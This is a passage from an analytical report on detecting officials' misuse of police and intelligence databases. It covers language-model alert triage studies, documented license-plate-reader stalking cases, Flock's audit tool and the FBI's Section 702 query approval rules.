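The model might also dismiss real cases. When Canale had language models review alerts, they removed about 90% of the false alarms but also discarded all the alerts for 31% to 44% of the attacks that earlier stages had detected. Applied to the 4 million lookups, those rates would leave about 4,000 false alarms and between 121 and 149 true flags. About one flag in 30 would be true, instead of one in 186, which is a big improvement for the reviewers. But the queue would lose at least 67 improper lookups that the detector had caught.

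Canale reduced the losses by limiting which alerts the model could dismiss. The most serious alerts went straight to people, and the model could close others only when it reported high confidence. In three simulations, this system found 61% of the attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and Google's Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 attacks whose detection depended on it. In three new simulations, it lost four. The rules that sent alerts to the model were a bigger weakness. The system found 88% of attacks of the kinds Canale had used to tune the rules, but 17% of other kinds.

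The choice of model can matter more than the safeguards. Flynt tested ten models on 51 simulated days of company records, about 96% of which were harmless. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both got an overall F1 score of 0.80 out of 1. F1 combines the share of accused people who are guilty with the share of guilty people who are accused. In their final verdicts, both models accused the two guilty employees who counted towards the score and one innocent man whose account had been hijacked.

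But when Flynt gave the models records from before anyone had misbehaved, DeepSeek flagged one of 48 innocent employees (2%) and Llama flagged 39 (81%). The overall score did not reflect this difference because it covered only the final verdicts, after a second stage had discarded most of the false suspicions. Among 11,000 officials, the same rates would mean investigating about 230 innocent people with DeepSeek and 8,900 with Llama. An agency choosing a detector should ask for its false-alarm rate on innocent staff as well as its overall score.

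One of Flynt's guilty employees also read other departments' work tickets, which is close to what B did. None of the ten models correctly listed this among her offences, though the scoring accepted only exact labels, so some may have noticed it and described it in other words. The models still caught her through other signs, such as her odd working hours and irritable messages, but B might not leave any.

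Henshaw and Karmakar report a more encouraging result with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote 75 descriptions of login activity from a test network, 20 of which were suspicious but borderline. Fixed rules caught 20% of the borderline cases, statistical anomaly detection 15%, and the model 80%. The model had an advantage because each description already put the relevant events together in a sentence, such as several failed logins followed by a success from the same address. In B's case, the hard part is finding the 12 related lookups among 412.

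Going by its reported accuracy, the model also wrongly flagged about two of the 24 normal descriptions in the 75-case test, or about 8%. At that rate, 4 million lookups would produce more than 300,000 false alarms.

### Tests without police data

None of these studies used logs of police or other officials looking up members of the public. Most used data from simulated companies, where honest behaviour may be too regular. Kantchelian and colleagues criticise CERT, one such dataset, because its creators generated normal activity by random sampling, which makes it more predictable than real work and may make false alarms look rarer than they would be. Kausar and colleagues wrongly describe CERT as a real company's data. Because it is simulated, their results on it don't show how their detector would perform in a real organisation.

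Misuse is also far too common in most of the tests. It makes up 1.3% of the employee-days in Kausar and colleagues' data, about 200 times the base rate in the 4 million lookups, and 46% of the sample in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026). That paper's system uses one language model to compare each short run of events with similar ones from the same user's past and list signs of risk, and a second to judge the lists in order. It beat the best earlier language-model method by 11.4 F1 points. The comparison with the user's past helped weaker models most, while stronger ones did about as well without it.

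Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge that their sample doesn't reflect how rare misuse is, although it allows a fair comparison between methods. If a detector caught 90% of the misuse and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, nearly nine in ten of its flags would be correct on their sample, but only about one in 1,850 would be correct on the 4 million lookups.

Canale also tried his detectors on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, during which a team of testers had posed as attackers. Even with 100 false alarms allowed per day, only one alert found any of the testers' activity. The baselines flagged users who logged in to a machine for the first time, and real users did this so often that it produced 32,000 flags a day. Police officers likewise spend much of their day looking up people they have never searched for before, so a first search for someone would be an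 equally poor sign of misuse.

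## Recorded misuse against chosen individuals and how it came to light

Real cases show what officials do with their access, and who catches them, better than simulations do. Most of the recent cases come from the United States and involve Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that supplies license plate readers to police. Flock has more than 120,000 cameras and about 140,000 active users, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*.

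### From five searches to 2,048

One of the most intrusive cases was also one of the smallest, with five unauthorised searches according to The Marshall Project's *The Troubling Personal Side of Public Surveillance*. A police officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, allegedly used Flock to check whether his girlfriend had gone to a clinic to end a pregnancy. According to an investigator's affidavit, he texted her that he had verified she didn't go, and later contacted the clinic to try to get her medical records. The woman complained to a different police department. Prosecutors charged the officer with misconduct in public office, and he pleaded not guilty.

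In Milwaukee, prosecutors said that police officer Josue Ayala had searched for a woman he was dating and her former partner more than 170 times in about two months. The two found out by entering their plates on Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects police search logs, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026). The institute is a law firm that is suing two cities over plate readers. Ayala first pleaded not guilty but admitted one misdemeanour count of attempted misconduct in June 2026, according to Novara Media's *US Police Are Using AI Surveillance Cameras to Stalk Partners and Exes* (2026).

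Search logs show Michael Steffman, the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, looked up the cars of his former girlfriend, Marci Bakely, and her teenage daughter about 600 times. Bakely couldn't understand how he always knew where she was, and says she asked a mechanic three times to check her car for trackers. Steffman eventually told her he had used a Flock camera, but only once, and she believed him. Months later she learned the real number from the website Have I Been Flocked. State investigators arrested Steffman in November 2025, but he died before trial.

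A patrol officer in Shively, Kentucky, allegedly made 2,048 searches between January and May 2026 for two vehicles registered to the mother of his child. KSL's *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system* reports that he gave a drug investigation as the reason, but police say she was never the subject of one. Flock's audit software flagged the searches on 24 August, and he was in custody the next day. He is charged with official misconduct and unlawful access to a computer.

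Unlike in the other cases, prosecutors say the police chief of the Illinois village of Holiday Hills combined two sources, license plate readers and the state police database LEADS, to track six people he knew, including three women he had been involved with. Shaw Local's *Holiday Hills police chief charged with official misconduct* (2026) reports that he allegedly looked up one woman's ex-boyfriend on the plate readers 140 times, 86 of them while off duty. Focal News' *Island Lake Police Assume Patrols in Holiday Hills After Chief's Misconduct Charges* (2026) gives a total of more than 300 searches and reports that the chief has resigned.

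A New Zealand case comes closer to official B. *Officer inappropriately accessed Police database for personal reasons* (2025), a summary by the country's police oversight body, the IPCA, describes a complaint that an officer had read the complainant's records and obtained the address of the complainant's ex-partner. Police then audited the officer's searches and found several more, made off duty, for vehicles connected to the ex-partner. The officer admitted having no work reason to view the ex-partner's records, but said the vehicle searches were for work. Police handled it as an employment matter, and the summary mentions no criminal charge.

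The table adds two US cases. 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People* describes an officer in Orange City, Florida, who searched for his ex-girlfriend's license plate at least 69 times, her mother's 24 times and her father's 15 times. In Little Rock, Arkansas, an audit found that an officer had searched for an ex-girlfriend's plates 28 times in 10 days.

| Place | People searched for | Searches | Sources | How someone noticed | Outcome so far |
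|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menasha | 1 | 5 | Plate reader | The woman complained | Charge, not-guilty plea |
| New Zealand | 2 | A few | Several kinds of police record | One of the two complained | Employment process |
| Little Rock | 1 | 28 | Plate reader | Audit | Dismissal |
| Orange City | 3 | At least 108 | Plate reader | A colleague saw his screen | No-contest plea, probation |
| Milwaukee | 2 | More than 170 | Plate reader | Both people checked a public log site | Guilty plea |
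| Holiday Hills | 6 | More than 300 | Plate reader and state police database | Unclear | Charges |
| Braselton | 2 | About 600 | Plate reader | He told her, then she checked the log site | Charges, death before trial |
| Shively | 1 | 2,048 | Plate reader | Flock's audit software | Charges |

### Why a volume limit would miss most of them

Most of these officers are more like official C, who searched for one car 2,000 times, than official B. A volume limit might still miss them, because their searches were often spread over many months. The alleged improper searches come to about 15 a month in Holiday Hills and Orange City, 46 in Braselton, 85 in Milwaukee and 450 in Shively.

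If each of these officers had also made 400 proper lookups a month, like the three invented officials, none would have exceeded a limit of 1,000. The alarm based on an official's own past, which went off at 640, would have caught only the Shively officer. This comparison is rough because a small-town chief might make far fewer searches. If Steffman normally made 40 a month, with a standard deviation of 15, his extra 46 would have barely set off an alarm at three standard deviations.

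Counting how often an officer searches for the same plate would work much better. Few officers have a work reason to look up one car 28 times in 10 days, so this count could pick out nearly every US case in the table, though it would probably miss the Menasha and New Zealand cases.

Some officers made so many searches that almost any check of the log would have caught them. An officer in Lufkin, Texas, allegedly ran more than 10,000 searches for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew. In Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, a deputy looked up his ex-fiancée's license plate thousands of times over several years, and the sheriff's office dismissed him only after a reporter asked about it.

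### Victims, reporters and colleagues

The Institute for Justice found that internal investigations first uncovered only a few of the dozens of stalking cases it analysed. Most emerged because victims went to the police, usually to report stalking in general. Reporters found others, including at least five on the institute's list, by reading search logs or asking about them. In Pinellas County, Florida, journalists noticed unusual patterns in a department's audit data, and investigators later accused a deputy of searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date.

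Victims often learn of the searches because the officer reveals to them what he found. The Orange City officer called his girlfriend to show her videos of herself driving. A police lieutenant in Kechi, Kansas, who later pleaded guilty to computer crime and stalking, described to his ex-wife the restaurant where she had just celebrated her birthday. If an official instead compiled a profile of a rival and quietly passed it to a friend, the rival would be much less likely to find out and complain.

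Colleagues can also notice misuse, but they don't always report it. A colleague of the Orange City officer saw a plate-reader image on the officer's screen and told him to stop before he got into trouble. In Milwaukee, the department assigned a detective to investigate Ayala, and prosecutors later charged that detective with misusing Flock himself.

The log may also record the wrong person's name. An officer in Indianapolis allegedly used another officer's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. A deputy in Hall County, Georgia, asked a co-worker to run searches on people she knew, and the co-worker made 10 unauthorised searches for someone without access. A check on each user's totals would have attributed these searches to the account holder.

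### The national counts

Officials misused databases in similar ways before plate readers were common. An Associated Press investigation, summarised by EFF, found that from 2013 to 2015 more than 325 officers and other staff were fired, suspended or resigned over unauthorised database searches, and another 250 cases led to lighter penalties. The targets included ex-partners, neighbours, celebrities and journalists. A Colorado marshal had his deputies look up every white pickup truck they saw because his girlfriend was seeing a man who drove one.

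In August 2026, The Washington Post counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of or charged with misusing license plate readers. In 26 of the cases, investigators and prosecutors said the officers were spying on partners, ex-partners, an ex's new partner or women they wanted to meet. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the 50 cases.

The largest current count is the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), which listed 279 incidents by early December 2026. The count includes many incidents other than misuse by an individual official, such as police stops of innocent drivers after a camera misread a plate, and illegal data sharing by agencies. Some entries give no detail beyond the fact that an officer misused Flock, so the list doesn't show how many people the officer searched for.

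The total has risen quickly, from more than 140 at the launch on 12 August, according to the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026), to 170 two weeks later. But the database includes searches from several years ago that came to light only recently, so the rise doesn't show that misuse itself doubled in four months.

The count also depends on where people look for misuse. Jarrett (2026), in *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use*, reports that 57 of the 170 incidents were in Georgia, which has about 3% of the US population. Many Georgia departments had recently audited their logs, and state law makes plate-reader misuse a crime in its own right, so cases there are more likely to lead to an arrest and a news story. Georgia officers may also misuse plate readers more than others do.

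Few of the recent cases have reached a verdict. A California jury convicted a former deputy of 10 charges, including stalking and unauthorised access to data, and a judge sentenced him to six years. Prosecutors said he had also hidden a camera in a bathroom. The Orange City officer pleaded no contest to unauthorised use of computers and received five years' probation and a $618 fine. In Idaho, a sheriff who had searched for his wife's car hundreds of times said he was checking the system's reliability. The attorney general brought no charges because he could not prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and plate-reader misuse is not a separate offence in the state.

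### Flock's audit tool

In April 2026, Flock introduced Audit Assistance, which scans officers' searches for suspicious activity, such as repeated searches for one vehicle or searches by off-duty officers, and notifies supervisors in the app. According to Croft (2026), in *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool*, it compares searches with the agency's normal usage. Neither Croft nor The Washington Post reports how many repeated searches trigger an alert, over what period, or how often alerts are false.

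The feature was optional at first, and only about a quarter of agencies had turned it on by August. On 13 August, Flock announced that every police customer would have to adopt it by 1 January 2027. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that the system will lock out any user whose behaviour it flags until the agency has reviewed the case. Officers will also have to enter a case code with each search, except in emergencies.

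An automatic lockout could prevent some misuse as well as detect it. The Shively officer allegedly made 241 searches, about 12 a day, between 17 April and 6 May, while a protection order was in force against him. A lockout in January might have stopped most of the 2,048 searches. Instead, the software flagged them more than three months after the last one, by which time the woman had gone to court.

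The software could also wrongly flag an officer and lock them out of the plate readers in the middle of a shift, which gives Flock a reason to make the tool less sensitive. The review is internal, and in Braselton the person responsible for supervising the department was the one misusing the system.

Savannah's police department dismissed six employees in August after the tool identified possible misuse, and Flock says a department in Albany, Georgia, dismissed five officers after similar alerts. Audits have also found misuse involving relatively few searches. An audit at the police department in Conyers, Georgia, led to charges against a dispatch supervisor over a little more than 30 searches in about three months. In Habersham County, an internal audit found that a deputy had tracked someone he was dating, which officials called an isolated incident.

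Critics accept that the tool finds some misuse but question how much it misses. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) notes that nobody has independently evaluated it. Flock treats the arrests as proof that its safeguards work, but outsiders can't tell whether the tool catches 95% of misusers or 5% without knowing how many officers misuse the system. The Washington Post's 46 Flock cases would imply about 48 misusers if they were 95% of the total, and 920 if they were 5%.

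Forty-six known cases among Flock's 140,000 active users is about one in 3,000, but that is the rate at which officers have been accused or charged. It measures misuse only if nearly all misusers get caught. This undermines the defence offered by David Ulevitch, a partner at one of Flock's investors, who called the number of known cases "infinitesimally small".

Flock could measure its detection rate without knowing the true number of misusers. A police department could have volunteers look up their own cars in planned searches, some repeatedly and some only once or twice, and see which volunteers the software flagged. Google ran a similar test when it asked employees to behave suspiciously and checked how many its detector found. This would test only the behaviour the volunteers thought to imitate, but it would be much more informative than a list of arrests.

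Comparing two ways of finding misusers could also help estimate how many there are. Suppose complaints identify 20 officers in a state, audit software identifies 30, and six officers are in both groups. The software therefore caught six of the 20 officers found through complaints, or 30%. If it caught the same share of all misusers, there would be 100 in total. But an officer who searches thousands of times is more likely both to be flagged by the software and to frighten a victim into complaining. This would increase the overlap between the groups, so 30% would overstate the share the software catches and 100 would understate the total.

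More recent audits don't resolve the dispute. Abusaid (2026) reports in *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* that an audit of 115,578 searches flagged 0.07% of them, or roughly 79, for further review. That rate is more than ten times the 0.006% rate of misuse in the base-rate example, but some of the flagged searches may have been proper, and the audit may have missed some improper ones. New cases are still appearing. On 3 December, Ritter and Parker (2026) reported in *Saline County Sheriff's Office suspends use of Flock system after deputy charged* that an Illinois sheriff had suspended use of the system after prosecutors charged a former deputy.

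### Critics, public figures and business rivals

The published cases mostly concern partners and former partners, but a few have a more political motive. The Institute for Justice lists an allegation that police in Lenexa, Kansas, tracked a writer who had criticised them in a column. In Waukesha County, Wisconsin, several deputies searched for a man's car more than 100 times, allegedly because he had complained about one of them. An officer and an analyst in Akron, Ohio, tracked a prominent activist and entered "activist recording" as the reason. These cases involve more than one person or a whole department, so they may reflect a shared attitude to critics more than a private grudge.

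Italian prosecutors allege that people connected with Equalize, a private investigation agency in Milan, compiled dossiers using unauthorised access to police databases. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Equalize* reports that the prosecutors have asked a court to try 74 defendants, including a banker and the legal affairs director of the energy company Eni. They count 832 alleged victims, among them the sprinter Marcell Jacobs and the business executive Paolo Scaroni.

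The prosecutors had already asked in April 2026 for the agency's former owner, Enrico Pazzali, to stand trial, according to LaPresse. The allegations against others under investigation include corruption to obtain confidential data, illegal wiretapping and slander. Some charges have ended in plea bargains, but a request for trial is not a conviction.

The Equalize case shows that people may pay for detailed files on rivals and public figures, and that compiling them doesn't require a language model. It is much weaker evidence on whether a search limit would miss one dossier, because an operation that targets 832 people has both breadth and depth, and may leave hundreds of times as many traces as an official who profiles one person. Most of the accused are also from outside the police, so the case is poor evidence of what an official does alone with a valid login.

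None of the published accounts of these cases mentions an official using a language model to compile a profile. The AI in these cases read number plates from photographs or, in Shively, helped catch the officer. However, the plate-reader log would not show whether an officer had copied records into a chatbot, and investigators might never ask. The argument that AI will make such profiles more common therefore still rests on the experiments with public data, not on recorded misuse.

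### Whether deep misuse is rare or missed

Most of the known cases involve repeated searches in a single system. This could be because few officials compile profiles from several sources, or because those who do rarely get caught. The number of known cases isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The same set of known cases can come from very different populations of misusers. Suppose investigators know of 100 misusers, of whom 90 searched repeatedly for one plate and 10 compiled a profile from few lookups. If investigators caught half of each group, there are 200 misusers, and 10% are profilers. If they caught half of the repeat searchers but only 2% of the profilers, there are 180 repeat searchers and 500 profilers, so profilers are 74% of the total.

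Full profiles are probably fairly rare among officers who stalk a partner, because such an officer often already knows where she lives, what she drives and who her relatives are, and mainly wants to know where she is today. An official who targets a journalist or a rival starts with less information and has more use for a profile, but few known cases are of this kind.

The way these cases came to light also hides how deep the misuse went. Flock's audit tool and Have I Been Flocked both work from plate-reader searches, so neither would show whether a stalker had also opened the target's driving licence record and criminal history. Some cases may therefore be recorded as single-source because nobody checked the other systems.

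Several investigations that looked further found more than plate-reader searches. An officer in Joplin, Missouri, resigned over hundreds of searches for one plate. Prosecutors charged him months later, after investigators concluded that he had used police databases to monitor several girlfriends. In Stow, Massachusetts, a woman who said she had changed her identity to escape an abusive officer found his searches on Have I Been Flocked. The police department accuses him of using other databases as well. Both cases suggest that the plate-reader log can understate the depth of misuse, though neither is evidence of a profile as complete as B's.

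An audit could test the two explanations by choosing officers at random and checking their searches in every system against their assigned work. If deep misuse is rare, few cases should combine several kinds of record. If existing checks miss it, such cases should make up a much larger share of the misuse in the random sample than of the misuse already caught.

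## The FBI's separate rules for bulk searches and for sensitive targets

The FBI has one rule for searches that cover many people and another for searches on politicians, journalists and religious figures. It adopted both after repeated violations involving a single collection of intercepted messages. The bureau's published figures on these searches are unusually detailed, so they give better evidence than most police records of what each kind of rule can do.

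### Section 702 data and US person queries

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law on collecting the messages of foreigners abroad, expired in June 2026 but still governs existing collection. US agencies obtain the messages from American communications companies and had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They are not allowed to target Americans, but they collect the messages that Americans exchange with a target. A US person query is a search of this material with a term, such as a name or phone number, that is reasonably likely to identify a specific US person. US persons include citizens, permanent residents and American companies.

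The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) sets out three conditions for a search. The analyst must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design the search to avoid retrieving unnecessary material. This is a staff report that the board's members did not vote on.

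FBI staff can search only Section 702 messages collected from targets relevant to the bureau's full national security investigations, about 3% of all targets in 2025. An analyst who searched for a former partner would probably find nothing unless one of those targets had written to or about the partner. The data is therefore a poor source for a stalker, although the rules for searching it could apply to databases a stalker would find more useful.

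### Attorney approval for batches

The FBI's system lets an analyst run many search terms as a batch, such as every number in a captured terrorist's phone, with one written reason for all of them. Each term must meet the three conditions on its own. If one fails, auditors count every term in the batch as improper, so two bad numbers in a batch of 50 make 50 violations.

From about 2016, Justice Department auditors found more and more improper searches, many by staff who had fundamentally misunderstood the rules. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) recounts that in 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme, found that the FBI's search procedures, as staff applied them, violated the law and the Fourth Amendment. Between 2019 and 2021, the auditors found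 tens of thousands of improper searches that had been run in batches.

In June 2021, the FBI began to require an attorney's approval for any batch of 100 or more search terms. That summer it also stopped including Section 702 data by default in searches of its main system. The old default had led many staff to search that data by accident. Users now have to choose to include it.

The number of US person queries fell from 3,171,012 in the first half of 2021 to 223,041 in the second. Nearly all of the first-half queries came from a few huge batches, the largest volume in the record, which one user ran to trace possible American victims of a Russian cyber threat. Much of the fall would therefore have happened without the new rules, once that work ended.

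A threshold of 100 also left a gap, because an analyst with 300 names could run four batches of 75 without consulting an attorney. The FBI closed this gap in September 2023 by requiring an attorney's approval for batches of any size, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in April 2024.

Since September 2023, auditors have found only a few improper searches in batches. Most of those occurred because the attorney and the analyst disagreed about what the attorney had approved. The FBI introduced new training and other checks over the same period, so attorney approval isn't the only reason for the low number, but it probably helped. An attorney who reads a batch before it runs can prevent hundreds of violations by correcting one mistake.

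Staff still use batches despite the requirement, running 673 searches this way in 2024 and 3,486 in 2025. The FBI has not formally studied the increase, but suggests it happened because staff became more familiar with the rules, operations were busier, and the bureau had to find more material to disclose in court cases.

### Approval for politicians, journalists and religious figures

A limit on batch searches does not protect a senator whom an analyst looks up once. *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by the Brennan Center, a policy institute that wants such searches to require court approval, lists past searches on members of Congress, journalists, political commentators and protesters. It also lists searches on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, a case that was both very broad and aimed at politically sensitive targets.

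After several prominent violations, the FBI introduced a second rule in 2022 that requires staff to get approval before they search for a political, media or religious organisation, or for someone prominent in one. An FBI attorney decides on searches for religious figures, and the deputy director, the bureau's second most senior official, decides on searches for politicians and journalists. Congress wrote the rule into law in 2024 and barred political appointees from taking part in the approval. The rule applies even to a single search.

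The FBI made 227 of these sensitive searches in 2024 and 839 in 2025. It told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that the number probably rose because of operational need and because staff understood the requirement better, but it had not formally examined the increase. If staff had previously failed to recognise some searches as sensitive, a higher count could mean that the rule was working better. It could also mean that the FBI was taking more interest in politicians and reporters. The totals don't show which explanation is right, and the board's public report doesn't break them down into politics, media and religion.

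The rule also depends heavily on the deputy director's judgement. Dan Bongino, who took the post in March 2025, declined a voluntary interview with the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General about his role in these approvals. The inspector general did not try to compel him, mainly because Bongino had held the post for only the last few weeks of the period under review.

### People the list leaves out

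The FBI's list once included people and organisations linked to American universities. Congress left them out of the 2024 law, and the bureau then dropped them from its own rule. Ordinary protesters and a reporter's confidential source might not count as prominent either.

Former partners, neighbours and business rivals were never on the FBI's list of sensitive targets. They would be hard to add because, unlike a senator's office, their relationship to the searcher changes with who runs the search. An FBI attorney who saw a woman's name on a request would have no reason to think it sensitive, even if she was the searcher's former partner. Unlike the FBI's list, the IRS's ban on looking up ex-spouses and friends depends on who is searching.

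The 2024 law covers her in a different way, by requiring a supervisor or an attorney to approve every US person query in advance. There is an exception for emergencies that threaten someone's life or safety. Suppose an FBI analyst had ten search terms for a former partner, who is not prominent in politics, media or religion. The rules would have applied as follows:

| Rule | Began | Ten terms in one batch | Ten separate searches |
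|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney approves batches of 100 or more | June 2021 | No approval | No approval |
| Approval for sensitive targets | 2022 | No approval | No approval |
| Attorney approves every batch | September 2023 | Attorney | No approval |
| Approval for every US person query | 2024 | Attorney | Supervisor or attorney |

Before searching, the analyst would also have to write down specific facts suggesting that the search would find foreign intelligence. An FBI auditor would review the search afterwards, and a Justice Department attorney would review it within 180 days. This is a much stronger check than requiring a log entry such as "follow-up enquiry", because the analyst would have to invent a link to a foreign threat that three people would believe.

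An analyst could still get past these checks. The Justice Department's auditors examine the written reason, the search term, the date and the analyst's name, none of which shows that the analyst used to live with the woman. The rule also covers only searches that the FBI has identified as concerning a US person. The inspector general notes that the Justice Department doesn't review all the others, so it could miss a search for an American whom nobody had labelled as a US person.

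The approvals also protect a person only in searches of Section 702 data. The same FBI system searches several collections together, and an analyst who doesn't choose to include Section 702 data doesn't need the approvals. Other rules govern the rest of the bureau's files, but those files are much more likely to contain the woman's address than a foreign suspect's email is.

Few police forces could approve every search. The FBI used 7,413 search terms for US persons in 2025, or about 20 a day. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 4 million lookups in the earlier example, the work would take about 400 full-time staff. An officer at the roadside also couldn't wait for approval.

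### The participants filter

For about a decade, FBI staff could pick out one person's messages without any of these checks. From 2014, one of the bureau's main systems had a participants filter for the results of earlier searches. It listed the people in the retrieved messages and could show how often each appeared. An analyst could choose a name from the list, or type one into a search bar, to see that person's communications.

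Suppose an analyst searched for a foreign target's email address, retrieved messages involving 200 people, and then used a filter to select one American from the list. The log would record the search for the foreigner but not the selection of the American. The analyst could also use the filter without giving a reason or getting approval, because the FBI regarded it as a way of sorting results.

Justice Department auditors noticed the problem in August 2024. In February 2025, the department concluded that each use of the filter was technically a new search, and the FBI switched the filter off that month. Later that year, the bureau rebuilt it to record each use and show the usual prompts, then switched it back on.

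The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board thinks the risk to privacy was probably minimal because, except in rare cases, the filter showed only messages that the first search had already retrieved. The Justice Department judged that if the first search was proper, most uses of the filter would probably have met the standard too. It found no evidence that staff had used the filter for improper searches of Americans or of sensitive targets.

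The Brennan Center is much more critical. It argues that the FBI systematically broke the 2024 law, that the true number of US person queries in 2024 is probably unknowable, and that nobody should take the improved compliance rate at face value, because auditors never saw these searches. Goitein (2026), who works there, testified in January 2026 that the actual number might be much higher than the reported one.

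The board is probably right that the filter gave analysts access to little they couldn't already open. But an analyst who selects one name out of 200 has moved from a broad search to an interest in a particular person, and a reviewer looking for personal misuse needs a record of that selection. The lack of evidence of improper use is also weak reassurance, because the system had not recorded how staff used the filter. An AI agent's log would have the same gap if it kept only the original request.

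The repair may also have raised the number of recorded searches. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reports an increase from 5,518 to 7,413 searches, citing an FBI letter to Congress. Because the bureau now counts each use of the filter as a search, some of that increase could come from searches that went uncounted the year before.

### What the compliance rate measures

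Between April 2024 and April 2025, 98.66% of the FBI's US person queries complied fully with the rules, and 99.3% met the three basic conditions. These rates come from Justice Department audits of every search the FBI identified as a US person query. They leave out unrecorded uses of the filter and any searches that staff wrongly labelled as foreign. The inspector general relied on the department's judgements instead of re-examining individual searches.

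Violation rates are hard to compare with those from earlier years because auditors used to check only a sample of field offices, and one person could distort the result. From December 2023 to May 2024, the violation rate for all FBI searches, including those for foreigners, was 5.29%. Without the errors of one analyst who had misunderstood the procedures, it would have been 1.61%.

In most of the known violations, staff misapplied the rules rather than searching for personal reasons. Many of the earlier violations happened because staff didn't understand when they were allowed to search, while most of those after the 2024 law were administrative errors such as typos. In a report to Congress covering June 2023 to November 2024, the FBI said that every improper search it had reviewed was connected to an investigation.

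The bureau's disciplinary rules nevertheless cover a case like official B's, listing a search for a romantic interest as an example of intentional misconduct. A suspected offender immediately loses access to the data while the FBI's internal inspectors investigate.

A compliance rate is a poor way to detect deliberate misuse. One personal search among the 5,518 search terms of 2024 would lower the rate by less than 0.02 percentage points, and an analyst who invented a link to a real case would count as compliant unless a reviewer noticed. The figures are good evidence that approval and training reduce honest mistakes, but much weaker evidence about someone determined to misuse the data.

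### Searches that staff may be avoiding

The FBI's US person queries fell by 95% between 2022 and 2024. The surveillance court took the decline up to early 2024 as a sign that the bureau was intruding less on Americans' privacy. But several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general that staff might not be running searches they should, and could miss a serious threat as a result.

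The Justice Department suggested three possible causes: staff have to write a justification, complete a long form and get an attorney's approval; they are tired of constant audits; and they fear punishment for simple mistakes. Repeated negligence within two years can lead to retraining, loss of access and eventually reassignment. Compliance also affects field office leaders' annual reviews, and therefore their bonuses and chances of promotion.

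There are also anecdotal reports that some staff read through Section 702 messages by hand instead of searching them. This would be slow, and it could be worse for privacy, since an analyst looking for one person's messages would read many other people's too. It would also leave no search for an auditor to review.

Nobody knows how many of the searches no longer being run would have been proper. The witnesses relied mainly on conversations and impressions, and neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has studied the causes of the decline systematically. The bureau could learn more by having experienced attorneys review a random sample of recent investigations for searches that the rules allowed but nobody ran. Until it does, the 95% decline isn't clear evidence of either a success for privacy or a loss to security.

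### The expired law and the unpublished ruling

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire and that the old law still applies to them. According to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026), the surveillance court reportedly approved another year of collection in March 2026, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027.

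Congress had not renewed the law by early December. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that some members want to restore it through the annual defence bill. A coalition of more than 25 civil society groups opposes this and wants staff to get a court order before they search for Americans' private communications. One bill before Congress would require a warrant, so a judge would have to approve the choice of target. At present, an FBI employee approves searches.

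The court's March 2026 ruling could settle part of the dispute over filters, but it remains secret. The Brennan Center, citing The New York Times and The Washington Post, says the ruling describes a second, similar filter at the FBI and comparable tools at the National Security Agency and the CIA. *Senators* (2026), which relays WIRED's reporting, says the court objected to filters that bypassed the required approvals, written reasons or records. If these accounts are correct, the official counts for 2025 are incomplete too.

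The government's fact sheet, *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy*, says officials must review significant rulings for release within 180 days. That period ended on 13 September. The privacy group EPIC sued for the ruling on 24 November, and the government had not published it by 4 December.

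## Checks that test the reason for a lookup instead of counting lookups

Few agencies could have a person approve every lookup, as the FBI does with searches for Americans in its Section 702 data, so software would have to do most of the checking. It can compare a lookup with the official's current cases or with people the official knows, though it can't detect intent. An agency can also have reviewers examine a random sample of lookups, or show the log to the people whose records its staff opened.

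### Stated reasons and case numbers

The simplest check is a box in which the official types a reason. In June 2025, Flock introduced a tool meant to block license plate searches for forbidden purposes, such as abortion-related searches in Illinois. According to the ACLU, officers quickly found that it accepted "investigation" or even "hehehe" as a reason. Flock then replaced the box with a menu, which in the ACLU's view gave officers a list of acceptable answers. The ACLU expects the required case codes that Flock announced in August 2026 to fail the same way.

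Whether they fail depends on what the system does with the code. An agency can test a case number more or less strictly, and each stricter test makes it harder for official B to look up his former partner:

| What the system tests | What B would need to pass |
|---|---|
| The field isn't empty | Any text |
| The number has the right format | An invented number |
| The case exists | Any colleague's case number |
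| The case names the person searched for | A case involving his former partner |
| The official is assigned to the case | A supervisor who put him on that case |
| The case calls for this kind of record | A case in which, say, her tax return matters |

Requiring the case to name the person probably makes the biggest difference. A police force has thousands of case numbers that B could cite, but few or none of them concern this woman. The Kentucky officer who gave a drug investigation as the reason for his searches would have failed this test, because police say the woman was never the subject of one.

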